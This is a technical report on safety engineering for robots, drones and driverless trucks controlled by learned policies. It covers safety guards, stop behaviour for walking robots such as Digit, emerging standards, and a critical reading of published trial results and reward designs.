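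The benefit of combining guards depends on whether they fail in the same situations. If two guards each miss one hazard in ten and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If both rely on the same camera and glare blinds it, they may still miss one in ten.

A guard can also increase the number of completed tasks. *WAtcher* (2026) tested a learned guard that predicts the consequences of a real robot arm's next movements. In 60 staged situations, such as a bottle in the arm's path, the policy alone caused a hazard 43 times and completed 18 tasks. With the guard, it caused six hazards and completed 44 tasks. In 60 similar situations without the hazard, the guard raised three false alarms. Six hazards in 60 is far too many for a safety function, but such a guard could reduce how often a certified guard behind it has to intervene.

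### Needless stops

A guard that stops the machine too often costs money and may tempt staff to weaken it. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about two metres wide. This was reasonable for their slow rover, but a warehouse manager who shortens a protective field for the same reason removes part of the protection.

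The time a truck loses by stopping depends heavily on how it restarts. If it brakes from 1.5 m/s at 0.75 m/s² and accelerates again at 0.5 m/s², it loses about 2.5 seconds plus the time it stands still. Ten such stops an hour hardly matter. If somebody has to walk over and reset the truck each time, and this takes five minutes, the same ten stops take up 50 minutes of every hour.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used recordings from a factory robot that built ten motors while workers were present to calculate how much time would have been lost under different safety strategies. The results suggest that three-dimensional sensing allows tighter zones and fewer needless stops, although the study did not attempt a full safety certification.

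A supervisor can also slow a robot down early. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) proposes one for Amazon's warehouse robots that can reduce speed in stages, to at most 1 m/s within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre. Negri's hazard analysis lists an unnecessary stop as an unsafe control action, because a robot that cannot move disrupts the work.

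With the illustrative brakes, these limits leave the truck enough room to stop for a stationary person. But slowing from 2 m/s to 1 m/s takes 2.6 metres, including the reaction time, so the truck has to start slowing when the person is still 4.6 metres away. Negri proposes requiring the perception system to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, which would allow 1,000 misses. So although the supervisor can make stops rarer, a certified scanner still has to stop the robot when the supervisor misses somebody. Amazon's framework was still in development, and a 30-day pilot on ten robots had not yet been scheduled.

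### Policies that lean on the guard

If the guard is active during training and its interventions carry no penalty, training does not teach the policy to avoid them. It may learn to drive at full speed towards people because the guard always brakes.

This matters even if the guard is very reliable. Suppose the guard fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, and staff test it once a year. If the policy needs the guard to prevent a collision many times a day, an accident will soon follow each failure, so there is about one accident per million hours. If the policy needs it only once in ten years, staff will usually find the fault first, and the rate falls to about one accident in 20 million hours.

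Thumm and colleagues tried to reduce interventions by penalising them, but found the penalty hard to set. On a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the policy triggered the shield. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy avoided triggering the shield regardless of the effect on the task, and performed much worse. Constrained training with a limit on interventions also failed to produce a useful policy for a robot arm near a person, even after extensive tuning.

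Checking the policy's whole action before starting it worked better. If the action might trigger the shield, the program replaced it with either a random action that passed the check or a shortened version of the original movement. The robot arm had triggered the shield in 2.5% of steps, or ten times in a 400-step run. Both methods reduced this to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance.

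A builder can also run the policy in simulation without the guard and count the collisions. Many collisions would show that the truck depends on the guard to avoid them, even if its record with the guard looks perfect.

### Hazards the guard cannot sense

SICK limits the height of the scan plane to 200 mm so that the scanner can reliably detect people lying on the floor. At that height, it detects legs and pallets but misses overhanging loads or a pipe sticking out of a rack at head height.

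Tipping is a different problem, because nothing needs to enter the field. A simple estimate for a rigid truck is that it tips in a curve when

v² / r > g × b / H

where r is the radius of the curve, g is 9.81 m/s², b is half the distance between the wheels on either side, and H is the height of the centre of gravity. With b = 0.5 metres and a raised load that puts H at 3 metres, a truck at 1.5 m/s tips if the radius is less than about 1.4 metres. With H at 1.5 metres, the limit is about 0.7 metres. A policy that has learned to turn sharply with a low load could therefore overturn the truck with a high one while the protective field is empty.

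A stop may even make things worse, since hard braking can throw a badly stacked load forwards. It also comes too late if the truck has already knocked goods off a shelf.

Engineers can add a guard for each of these hazards, such as a sensor for overhanging loads or a speed limit that depends on lift height and steering angle. Each guard is another safety function that needs its own evidence. The approach still works, but the guarding becomes more complex and covers only the hazards identified in the hazard analysis.

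### Machines that cannot simply stop

The argument for a simple guard is strongest when stopping is safe. A truck can usually stop safely on level ground, although it could block an escape route. Stopping is not safe for a balancing pendulum or for a legged robot that falls when its motors stop. Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025) argue in *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications* that emergency braking alone is not enough for mobile robots in busy public spaces.

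Such machines need a fallback that keeps controlling them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) trained a backup policy to make a robot avoid moving obstacles. The backup takes over when the estimated risk of a collision is too high. The method guarantees that the joints stay within their movement limits, but the evasive movements are learned, so certifying the fallback raises the same questions as certifying the original policy.

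Checking each step may also not be enough. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, put a safety layer around general-purpose robot policies using ATACOM, a method that restricts a robot to safe actions. ATACOM's developers acknowledge in AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* (2021) that it ensures safety at each step but not in the long term. They compare the robot to an animal that dodges every predator until a group surrounds it. A robot that can safely stand still can avoid this by stopping, but one that has to keep moving needs a guard that plans further ahead, with a model of everything that might close in on it.

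## Robots that use learned control

Cutting the power makes most industrial arms safe because brakes lock the joints, so conventional equipment can stop an arm without using the learned policy. A walking robot that loses power falls over, and a drone drops out of the air. Some controller therefore has to keep working until the robot is sitting or the drone is on the ground, and that controller may be the learned one.

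### Industrial arms

A learned policy for an arm typically chooses small movements of the gripper several times a second, and a conventional controller turns them into motor commands. Many of the best-known results come from laboratories. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a grasping policy on more than 580,000 attempts by real robots. The policy succeeded in 96% of its attempts to grasp objects it had not been trained on. At 600 picks an hour, a 4% failure rate would mean 24 failed grasps. A failed grasp inside a fence causes a delay while the arm tries again, but the builder of an unfenced arm also has to consider what happens if a part slips out of the gripper at full speed.

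Assembly needs more precision. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes policies trained directly on real robot arms. Training started from human demonstrations, and a person corrected the robot as it practised. After 1 to 2.5 hours, the policies succeeded nearly every time.

Training on the real arm avoids the sim-to-real gap, but it means an unfinished policy controls a real machine while somebody works close by. The fence, speed limit or force limit therefore has to protect that person from the start of training. Because training is so short, it is also tempting to retrain whenever a part changes. Retraining is tolerable if conventional equipment protects people and the new policy stays within the speeds, tools and loads covered by that equipment's assessment.

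Near people, the arm has to come to rest before anybody can reach it. Leaving out allowances for sensor errors, the necessary separation is

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the arm's speed, t_r the reaction time, t_s the braking time and b the distance the arm covers while braking. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, an arm moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.3 seconds. The arm needs a separation of about 0.9 metres. At 2 m/s, with the same braking force, it needs about 1.9 metres. A retrained policy that has discovered faster movements can thus invalidate the layout of a workstation, unless the safety controller enforces the old speed limit or adjusts the separation to the measured speed.

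Thumm et al. and Fraunhofer IKS added safeguards to their simulated robot arms. With safeguards like these, the learned policy mainly determines how often the work is interrupted.

Some hazards remain after the brakes lock. A vacuum gripper may drop its load when the power fails, and an arm that has pinned somebody's hand against a fixture keeps it pinned. ISO 10218-1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025), so the company that adds the gripper, the fixture and the policy has to deal with these hazards, even if the arm it bought is certified.

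### Walking robots

The policy does much more on a walking robot, because it has to keep the machine upright. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) showed that a policy trained in simulation could do this on ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. The robot's motors were hard to describe with equations, so the researchers trained a second neural network on measurements from the real motors to model them in the simulator. ANYmal then followed speed commands precisely, ran faster than it had before and got up after falls.

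Companies now use the same approach in commercial machines. The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries bins and parts in warehouses and factories. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, a supplier's account, describes how Agility trained the controller that coordinates Digit's legs, arms and body. Engineers built a model of the robot in a simulator and varied the width of the aisles, the grip of the floor, the lighting and the force of shoves. Reinforcement learning then refined the controller over millions of parallel practice runs.

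Agility also runs the policy in a second simulator, MuJoCo, which calculates contact forces differently. This is a sensible check, because a policy that walks well in one simulator and stumbles in the other has probably learned to rely on features of the software. But both simulators can make the same mistake, such as never including a loose sheet of plastic on the floor, so agreement between them does not limit how far they may differ from reality. NVIDIA gives no success rate for the work at customers' sites and no rate of falls, which is the figure an assessor would most want.

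A robot trained with shoves may also take a quick step to recover its balance that its route planner didn't choose, possibly towards the person who bumped into it. The space the builder keeps clear has to include room for these steps.

Physical barriers have protected people from most of the mistakes Digit could make. According to NVIDIA, Digits at the logistics company GXO work "alongside human crews". But *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, says that every model before Digit 5 had to work behind physical barriers. Both statements can be true if the crews work on the other side of the barrier. A buyer who read only NVIDIA's statement might not install one.

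### Why a walking robot cannot simply stop

Machine builders sort stops into categories. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered until the machine comes to rest, then lose power. A truck on level ground can use either.

A category 0 stop can be hazardous with a two-legged robot, because the robot can fall when its power is cut. A robot 1.75 metres tall that weighs 65 kg has about 33 joules of kinetic energy when it walks at 1 m/s. If its centre of gravity drops by 0.7 metres in a fall, the fall releases about 450 joules, nearly 14 times as much. Cutting the power to protect somebody standing beside the robot could therefore injure that person more seriously than a collision at walking pace would.

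The fall is also quick. If the robot behaves like a rigid rod that pivots at the foot, a small lean θ₀ grows after t seconds to

θ(t) = θ₀ × cosh(t × √(g/L))

where g is 9.81 m/s² and L is the height of the centre of gravity. With L at 0.9 metres, a robot that leans by 2° when the power fails leans by 30° about one second later. Real knees would buckle, so the actual fall could be faster.

Freezing the joints does not help either, because the body keeps moving. In the same simple model, a robot walking at speed v can come to rest only if it puts its foot down

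v / √(g/L)

ahead of its centre of gravity. At 1 m/s, that is 30 centimetres. If a pallet or somebody's foot already occupies that spot, the robot needs another step, and the controller has to find one in a fraction of a second.

Digit has a category 1 stop. Its motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Digit also has a safety controller for functions at performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

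It is easy to read too much into that rating, because a safety controller can reliably command a stop, but the balance controller has to carry it out, and a safety function is only as reliable as its weakest part. If the learned controller keeps the robot upright during the stop, it performs part of the safety function. It is then no longer separate from that function, as it is in a learned truck that can be certified. In the classification scheme for TR 5469, it moves from level C, where a driving policy belongs, to level A1. Under EU law, it could then need assessment by a notified body, depending on whether its behaviour counts as self-evolving.

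#### Ways around the problem

The builder can keep the barrier, so that people are out of reach when the robot falls. The policy then needs no safety rating, as long as the barrier can withstand the fall and opening the gate stops the robot. The disadvantage is that barriers take up a lot of space. Agility's chief business officer, quoted in Claims Journal, complained that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". Assuming he meant feet, the enclosures alone would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

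A wide empty space around the robot can replace the wall. Suppose a conventional scanner detects people, the system reacts in 0.3 seconds, and the robot then takes one second to fall. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers about 2.1 metres in that time. Adding the robot's height and the 0.3 metres it walks gives a clearance of about 4.1 metres, not counting outstretched arms or a load that flies forwards. This safety argument does not depend on the learned policy, but few warehouse aisles have that much room, and every false alarm would make an expensive robot fall.

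The builder could also develop a separate conventional controller that only brings the robot from walking to sitting, and use it as the fallback in a Simplex arrangement. This task is narrower than walking and carrying, so the controller should be easier to verify. Engineers would have to check which positions and speeds it can recover from with each load in the robot's hands.

A robot can cut power to some of its parts before others. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes "cooperative safety" as recognising a person and then powering off parts of the robot. Switching off the arms could remove the danger of crushing somebody while the legs continue to balance. It also shifts the weight the legs have to balance, so engineers would have to test the shutdown and the balancing together.

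#### Digit 5

In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, a robot for work without barriers. It monitors its surroundings for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or "assuming a seated position", according to the company, which Tangermann (2026) quotes in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Sitting down is a good response because a seated robot has little height left to fall from and can lose power safely.

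Sitting down takes time, though. If Digit 5 needed three seconds to notice a person, stop walking and sit, somebody approaching at 1.6 m/s would cover 4.8 metres in that time. A person who appeared two metres away at a blind corner would reach the robot while it was still sitting down. The safety of the manoeuvre would then depend on how well the robot balances while it crouches next to somebody.

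Digit's operating record cannot show that the robot meets performance level d or that it is safe around people. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if there were no dangerous failures in that time, the rule of three would only rule out rates above about one in 22,000 hours, while performance level d requires a rate below one in a million. The older models also worked behind barriers that kept people out of the robot's path. Their hours may show how often Digit drops a bin or falls, but they contain almost no evidence about what happens when it encounters a person.

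Detecting people matters as much as sitting down. Digit 5 uses artificial intelligence to recognise people, according to Claims Journal. If the risk assessment relies on that recognition, it is a safety function, regardless of how the leg control was trained. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, and the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January that year. The company may therefore be among the first to learn how a notified body interprets "self-evolving".

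### The standard for robots that balance

No existing standard fully covered robots like Digit. BSI gives three reasons for starting a new one. ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing machines from its rules for driverless trucks, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial sites. Agility itself proposed the new standard, according to Automation World. This is normal in standards work and useful here because few others have run such machines in factories, but it gives assessors and workers' representatives good reason to read the drafts closely.

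The result is ISO 25785-1. Its published scope covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard applies to two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover robots in homes or flying robots. A second part, for companies that integrate these robots into a workplace, is to follow.

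The scope thus defines the whole class by its lack of a safe stop, which is progress over standards that assumed a machine would stand still without power. It does not specify what the robot must do when power fails. Requiring the robot to reach a stable posture first would place heavy demands on the balance controller and a backup power supply. Accepting the fall and keeping people away would add no demands on the controller but would require much more floor space.

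The text was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's project data. A year later it was a committee draft open for consultation. It still has to go through a public enquiry and final approval before publication. DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard. Adoption alone would not give manufacturers a presumption of conformity with EU law, but builders can already use the draft to find hazards.

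Research has not filled the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, including how robots handle faults and falls. Fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology. Another new international standard, reported in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026), tests how walking robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles. A good result would show a buyer that the robot walks well, but not what would happen to a person it fell on.

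### Small drones

A drone has the same problem but can fall farther. Without air resistance, one that loses power at 60 metres would hit the ground at 34 m/s. Hovering is a safe state only while the battery lasts and nothing else flies through the same spot.

Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed SAFE-RL, a framework of 17 questions for people who build learned controllers. The questions cover three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. Developers have to support each answer with evidence. The researchers chose questions because an ordinary safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe, which can lead its writers to look only for confirmation.

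Three specialists tried the framework on their own applications. The abstract describes all three applications as small drones, but the third uses ground vehicles. The table summarises the specialists' published answers to two of the questions.

| Application | How does the system notice unfamiliar situations? | What does a human overseer see? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that avoid obstacles and keep apart | It compares observations with the training data and raises alerts at set thresholds | Proposed paths, smallest separations, errors, and whether a policy is stuck |
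| Drones that choose routes to save battery | No complete answer; the specialist assumes existing fault detection will help | Possible paths, with confidence and risks |
| Small ground vehicles | An algorithm based on the system's dynamics detects an adversary | Nothing, as only the people who train the system oversee it |

The drones that keep apart use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how unusual a combination of readings is:

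D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the current set of readings, μ is their average in training, and Σ describes how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. Suppose airspeed and motor power had a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1, since a fast drone normally uses more power. If airspeed is two standard deviations above average and power is two below, D is about 8.9. Separate limits on each reading would treat the two cases alike, although the second suggests a broken sensor or a dive.

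This alarm is useful and needs few resources, but unfamiliar conditions aren't always dangerous, and a drone can fly straight at a wire in ordinary ones. The alarm also protects people only if something acts on it. The answers mention a "fail-safe transition" for a stuck policy but don't describe where the drone goes next.

The exercise is most useful for finding gaps. The battery specialist admitted that the answer was incomplete, which is more useful to a reviewer than a confident yes, but the published table still has a tick beside it. Some other answers are plans, describing what the system "will" show. Dearstyne and colleagues publish no flight results, so an assessor could reuse the questions but would get no evidence from this work.

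#### A landing plan

The route-planning application shows what such a plan has to contain. A policy that earns reward for distance covered per charge gains by using the last of the battery, which is also the energy the drone needs to land. A conventional guard can prevent this by allowing the next leg of a route only if

E − E_leg ≥ E_landing

where E is the energy left, E_leg is what the leg needs, and E_landing is what the drone then needs to reach a landing site and descend.

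Suppose the nearest landing site is 400 metres away. At 10 m/s the drone gets there in 40 seconds, and descending 60 metres at 2 m/s takes another 30. Against a headwind of 5 m/s, the flight takes 80 seconds, so the reserve has to cover 110 seconds instead of 70. The guard needs a limit on the wind for the same reason that a shield on a truck needs a limit on braking. It also needs a controller that can still fly in that wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues tested a forest drone that succeeded in only 55% of its runs at 9 m/s, so the same policy would be a poor choice for the emergency landing.

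If two drones share the rule "descend straight down when in doubt" and one is above the other, a fault in the upper drone sends it into the lower one. The separation rules therefore have to reserve the air below each drone as well as the air around it, and somebody has to keep people off the landing sites. Even a good plan covers only faults that leave the drone able to fly. If a drone loses all power, protection has to come from a parachute, a very light drone or a route that avoids people.

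### Sold, certified, and certified as a policy

Marketing for these robots often conflates three claims: that a company has sold the robot, that an independent body has certified the robot or one of its parts, and that such a body has examined the learned policy itself and certified that it meets stated requirements. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the first is by far the easiest to support.

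Digit is a commercial product. Claims Journal reports that it works at nine customer sites and that Agility has about $300 million in multiyear orders, although the company's revenue in 2025 was only about $1.8 million. The evidence that Digit passed a field safety inspection at a working site is weaker. Gend's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a vendor's blog, relays Agility's own report of the result. A buyer should ask for the inspection report, because an inspection of a robot behind a barrier is little evidence that the same robot is safe without one. The level d rating applies to functions of the safety controller.

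| Machine | Sold or in use | Certificate or rating for the machine or its parts | Certificate for the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit before Digit 5 | In use at customers' sites | Safety controller for functions at level d; reported site inspection | NVIDIA's account of the training mentions none |
| Digit 5 | Presented in September 2026 | Claims Journal mentions none | Claims Journal mentions none |
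| Arms with learned grasping or assembly | Arms are on sale; the policies above were research | The arm can conform to ISO 10218-1 as an incomplete machine | The research measured task success |
| The SAFE-RL applications | Research | Answers to a questionnaire | Dearstyne and colleagues claim none |

None of these accounts gives an example of the third claim. That matters little for a fenced arm or a Digit behind a barrier, because nobody's safety depends on the policy and certifying it would add little. It matters more for a robot that walks among people and has to balance before it can stop. A certificate that covers the emergency-stop button, the safety controller and the wiring between them leaves out the policy that keeps the 65 kg robot from falling on someone.

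## Driverless trucks: learned driving and load handling

Unlike a walking robot, a driverless truck can stop without its learned policy, so a scanner and brakes can protect people while the policy drives. The most detailed public test of a learned policy on such a truck is from October 2026, by NVIDIA and Idealworks, a maker of mobile robots for warehouses and factories. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned policies with the conventional navigation software that the same truck uses in production.

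The truck, the iw.hub, has two driven wheels, a front camera and two 2D laser scanners. The production software uses the lasers and a map of the building. The learned policies have no map and detect obstacles only through the camera. They also receive the truck's speed and a short stretch of the route to the goal.

### How Idealworks trained the policy

Training had three stages, all in a digital twin, a detailed simulated copy of Idealworks' test hall. First, a neural network learned from 4.2 hours of random driving to predict what the camera would see next. Second, a policy built on this network learned to imitate a conventional path-following program from 3.9 hours of demonstrations. Third, the engineers froze that policy and used reinforcement learning to train another network that adds a correction to its commands:

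command = imitated command + learned correction

This design comes from *COMPASS* (2025), which aims to make one navigation policy work on robots of different shapes. According to NVIDIA, COMPASS uses no data from real robots at any stage.

The imitation policy alone reached the goal in about two thirds of simulated runs in new layouts. It also arrived at full speed, because the program it imitated never braked at the goal. The truck did not learn to stop there until the third stage.

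To narrow the sim-to-real gap, the engineers used NVIDIA's Cosmos, a program that turns simulated video into realistic-looking video. It changes textures and lighting but keeps the shapes and movements, so the recorded commands still match the new images. One policy learned from both the original and the realistic images, and a second learned only from the originals. A third learned in NVIDIA's own simulated buildings, without any training in the digital twin.

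For the two policies trained in the digital twin, the reinforcement learning took place in a single crowded layout. Each had 440 rounds of 45 seconds with 32 simulated trucks, which adds up to 176 hours of driving. The reward had four terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal, at each step | −1 |
| Pointing in the direction required at the goal | 2 |
| Reaching the goal | +2,000 |
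| Collision | −1,000 |

If only the two large terms are counted, a policy that reached the goal on one trip and crashed on the next two would score the same as a parked truck. The distance term makes parking even less attractive. No term covers clearance, so a near miss carries no penalty.

The training records fit these incentives. Between rounds 300 and 440, the average time to the goal fell from 12.2 to 10.2 seconds for the policy without realistic images, while collisions stayed at 24% of finished runs. For the policy with realistic images, the time fell from 15.6 to 10.6 seconds and collisions from 27% to 21%. Abi Hana and colleagues conclude that late in training the policies improved by arriving sooner rather than by avoiding collisions. The training program was adding random variations to the commands during these runs, so the finished policies should do somewhat better.

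### Results on the real floor

Each system drove about 30 trials per scenario. The table shows how many trials reached the goal.

| Scenario | NVIDIA's buildings only | Digital twin | Digital twin and realistic images | Production software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow aisles | 83.3% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Static obstacles | 6.7% | 54.8% | 83.3% | 100% |
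| Moving robots | 71.4% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Average | 65.3% | 82.9% | 91.7% | 100% |

The average of 91.7% weights an empty floor and an obstacle course equally. In each of the two harder scenarios, the best policy failed about one trip in six. At ten such trips an hour, staff would deal with a failed trip about every 36 minutes.

The samples are small. With 25 successes in 30 trials, the true success rate among static obstacles could plausibly be between 66% and 93%. The production software's 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%, though it also has a long record at other sites. "About 30" overstates the number of trials in some test conditions. Among moving robots, the best policy's published success, collision and stop rates fit 24 trials, with 20 successes, two collisions and 31 protective stops.

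Realistic images probably helped among static obstacles, where the gain of 28.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points. But each policy came from a single training run, and two runs with the same data can produce policies of different quality. Among moving robots, the difference of three points is too small to show an effect.

The trial gives no evidence about driving near people. The moving obstacles were other iw.hubs, and the network has labels for floor, forklifts, pallets, signs, dollies and iw.hubs, but not for people. After another robot entered its path, the best policy took an average of 6.2 seconds to slow down or turn, during which a truck moving at 1 m/s would travel more than six metres. The production software took an average of 3.1 seconds.

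### More collisions than failures

The safety figures for static obstacles are harder to interpret than the success rates.

| System | Success rate | Collisions per trial | Protective stops per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's buildings only | 6.7% | 0.28 | 20.60 |
| Digital twin | 54.8% | 0 | 1.70 |
| Digital twin and realistic images | 83.3% | 0.24 | 4.41 |
| Production software | 100% | 0 | 0 |

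Abi Hana and colleagues state that a collision ends the trial and counts as a failure. The best policy failed in 16.7% of its trials, so it should have had at most 0.17 collisions per trial, but the table lists 0.24.

Rounding does not explain the mismatch. Neither 0.24 collisions nor 4.41 stops per trial is possible with exactly 30 trials, but seven collisions and 128 stops in 29 trials give both. Perhaps one trial had no safety record, but there would still be seven collisions and only five failed trials. In the simulated copy of the course, the collision and failure rates agree, with 71% successes and 0.29 collisions per run. The appendices do not explain why they disagree on the real floor.

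The testers may have let some trials continue after a light contact, or counted several contacts in one failed trial. If the seven collisions happened in seven different trials, at most 23 of the 30 trials (77%) reached the goal without a collision. An assessor would need the record of each trial to know which of these happened.

The policy without realistic images hit nothing on this course but completed only 17 of 31 trials. The other 14 must have run out of time. Ranking the policies by success rate therefore puts this one, which got stuck, below the one that hit things. A stuck truck can block an escape route, but a warehouse manager might still prefer it to a truck that drives into racks.

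### Collisions despite the scanner

The truck had a working safety scanner that triggered stops throughout the trials, but it did not prevent the collisions. Abi Hana and colleagues do not explain why, though their description of the truck and its training suggests possible reasons.

The obstacles included dollies, low wheeled platforms that the iw.hub can fit under. In the simulator, the engineers placed an invisible solid block over each dolly so that the truck could not drive beneath it. A real dolly has no such block, and a flat laser beam at wheel height may pass between its wheels. The learned policy may also have detected dollies poorly. In simulated test images, the area its network labelled as dolly overlapped the true area by only 22%, compared with 95% for free floor. However, the production software used lasers to complete the same course without a collision, so lasers can detect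 these obstacles well enough for the truck to steer around them.

Another possible explanation is the truck's shape. The truck pivots around a point 0.40 metres behind its front and 1.03 metres ahead of its rear. When it turns 30° on the spot, the middle of its rear swings sideways by about half a metre. The camera faces forwards, so the policy has to rely on memory for what is beside the rear. If the protective field does not cover the area the rear sweeps through, the scanner will not stop the truck in time either.

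Differences between training and operation may have contributed. The simulator did not model protective stops, so the policy was not trained to stay out of the scanner's range. That probably explains many of the 4.41 stops per trial. The policy also issued ten commands a second in training, but the truck's computer managed only five to eight. At 1 m/s, this means the truck moves up to 20 cm between commands instead of 10 cm.

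To find the cause, engineers would need to know which part of the truck touched what, at what speed, and which protective field was active. The cause matters more than the policy's success rate because the safety argument for such a truck relies on the scanner, and a gap in the protective field would endanger people regardless of which software is driving.

At ten such trips an hour, the truck would make 44 protective stops an hour, which wears out relays and delays deliveries. An obvious next step is to add a simulated scanner to the training and penalise stops, though Thumm and colleagues found such a penalty hard to set. Abi Hana and colleagues list compliance with ISO 3691-4 among the work still to do before production use.

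### What the simulator missed

In 300 simulated runs each among static obstacles, the policy with realistic images succeeded in 71% and the policy without them in 72%. On the real floor, the rates were 83% and 55%. The simulated course was more varied than the real one, so the absolute rates are not directly comparable, but the simulation results clearly did not predict which policy would do better on the real floor.

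Simplifying the truck in the simulator can also make a policy look better than it is. An earlier version of the simulator moved the truck exactly as commanded, without modelling its motors or limits on acceleration. Policies trained and tested that way succeeded in 67% of runs in a simulated office, compared with 58% when the simulator calculated the wheels' movements. Idealworks chose the more realistic version despite its lower score.

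### Long routes and restricted zones

All three policies failed every simulated run to a distant goal behind an obstacle, because their only route was a straight line to the goal. For the real truck, the engineers added the production software's route planner. The best policy then reached such a goal in every trial, with no collisions or protective stops.

The policy follows the planner's curved routes badly, so a program replaces each route with a few straight legs, which may deviate from it by up to half a metre. A leg can therefore cut through the corner of a restricted zone that the planner had avoided. In an earlier version that followed the curved route directly, the truck entered restricted zones. Abi Hana and colleagues suggest checking every leg against the zones, but that would not be enough for safety, since the policy can also leave the route to avoid an obstacle. If a zone protects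 people, conventional equipment has to measure the truck's position and stop it at the boundary.

### When cameras see more than lasers

Finke, Martis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation*, found that cameras worked far better than a flat laser scanner. Their robot was a small DJI RoboMaster, but they were concerned with industrial obstacles, such as forklift tines and overhanging loads, which a horizontal laser beam can miss.

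A "teacher" policy first learned by reinforcement learning on simulated laser readings. The simulator enlarged the obstacles in these readings so that the teacher also detected their parts above and below the laser beam. A "student" network then learned to imitate the teacher using simulated distance images with added noise. On the real robot, another network estimates these distances from the images of four cameras.

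The teacher earned 10 points for entering the goal area and 50 for finishing, and lost 50 for a collision. If a run timed out, the final reward was zero. Ignoring the smaller terms, a teacher that crashed on about 55% of its trips and finished the rest would score as well as a robot that never moved. Unlike Idealworks' reward, this one also included a small penalty for coming within 0.7 metres of an obstacle.

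In 30 real runs, the student reached the goal 24 times and the teacher 11 times. Most of the teacher's failures were collisions with low obstacles outside the laser's plane. The comparison puts the laser at a disadvantage, because the teacher had trained with information that a real scanner cannot supply. The student's 80% success rate is no better than that of Idealworks' best policy among obstacles, even though the student's robot drove at no more than 0.5 m/s and nothing around it moved.

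This is a good reason to give a policy cameras, but they do not replace the safety scanner. Where only the cameras can see a hazard, the truck has no safety-rated protection against it. An assessor also has to test the student itself, because Finke and colleagues used the reward to train only the teacher. They trained the student on 28,838 successful runs, after removing every run with a collision.

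### Picking up a pallet

A forklift must avoid obstacles and also drive its forks into a pallet without pushing the pallet away. Oishi, Kato and colleagues at Toyota Central R&D Labs trained a policy for the pallet task, using a 1/14-scale model forklift, in *Visual-Based Forklift Learning System Enabling Zero-Shot Sim2Real Without Real-World Data* (2025). The policy receives images from two cameras beside the forks, the truck's speed and its last two commands, and it controls the throttle and steering.

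Before each run, the simulator draws a smooth curve from the truck to the pallet. The positive part of the reward is

R₊ = α₁/r_d + α₂/r_cd + α₃/r_cψ + α₄r_g

The first three terms grow as the forks get closer to the pallet (r_d), closer to the curve (r_cd) and better aligned with it (r_cψ). The last term is a bonus for reaching the pallet, when r_g changes from 0 to 1. Oishi and colleagues do not publish the weights (the α values). The printed formula has r_cd in both of the first two terms, but their explanation shows that the first should be r_d.

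There are also four penalties:

| Penalty | Condition | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The pallet moves faster than 0.01 m/s | Pushing the pallet |
| −(speed − 0.07)² | The truck exceeds 0.07 m/s | Driving too fast |
| −(change in command)² | At every step | Jerky driving |
| −1 | The truck is slower than 0.05 m/s and over 0.3 m from the pallet | Staying at the start |

The last penalty probably compensates for a flaw in the positive terms. The curve begins where the truck starts, so a truck that never moves is already on it, and the second term can become enormous. Without the penalty, the truck could get more reward by standing still than by fetching the pallet. It could still exploit the second term by creeping along the curve at just over 0.05 m/s, which avoids the penalty. The reward has no term for people or other vehicles.

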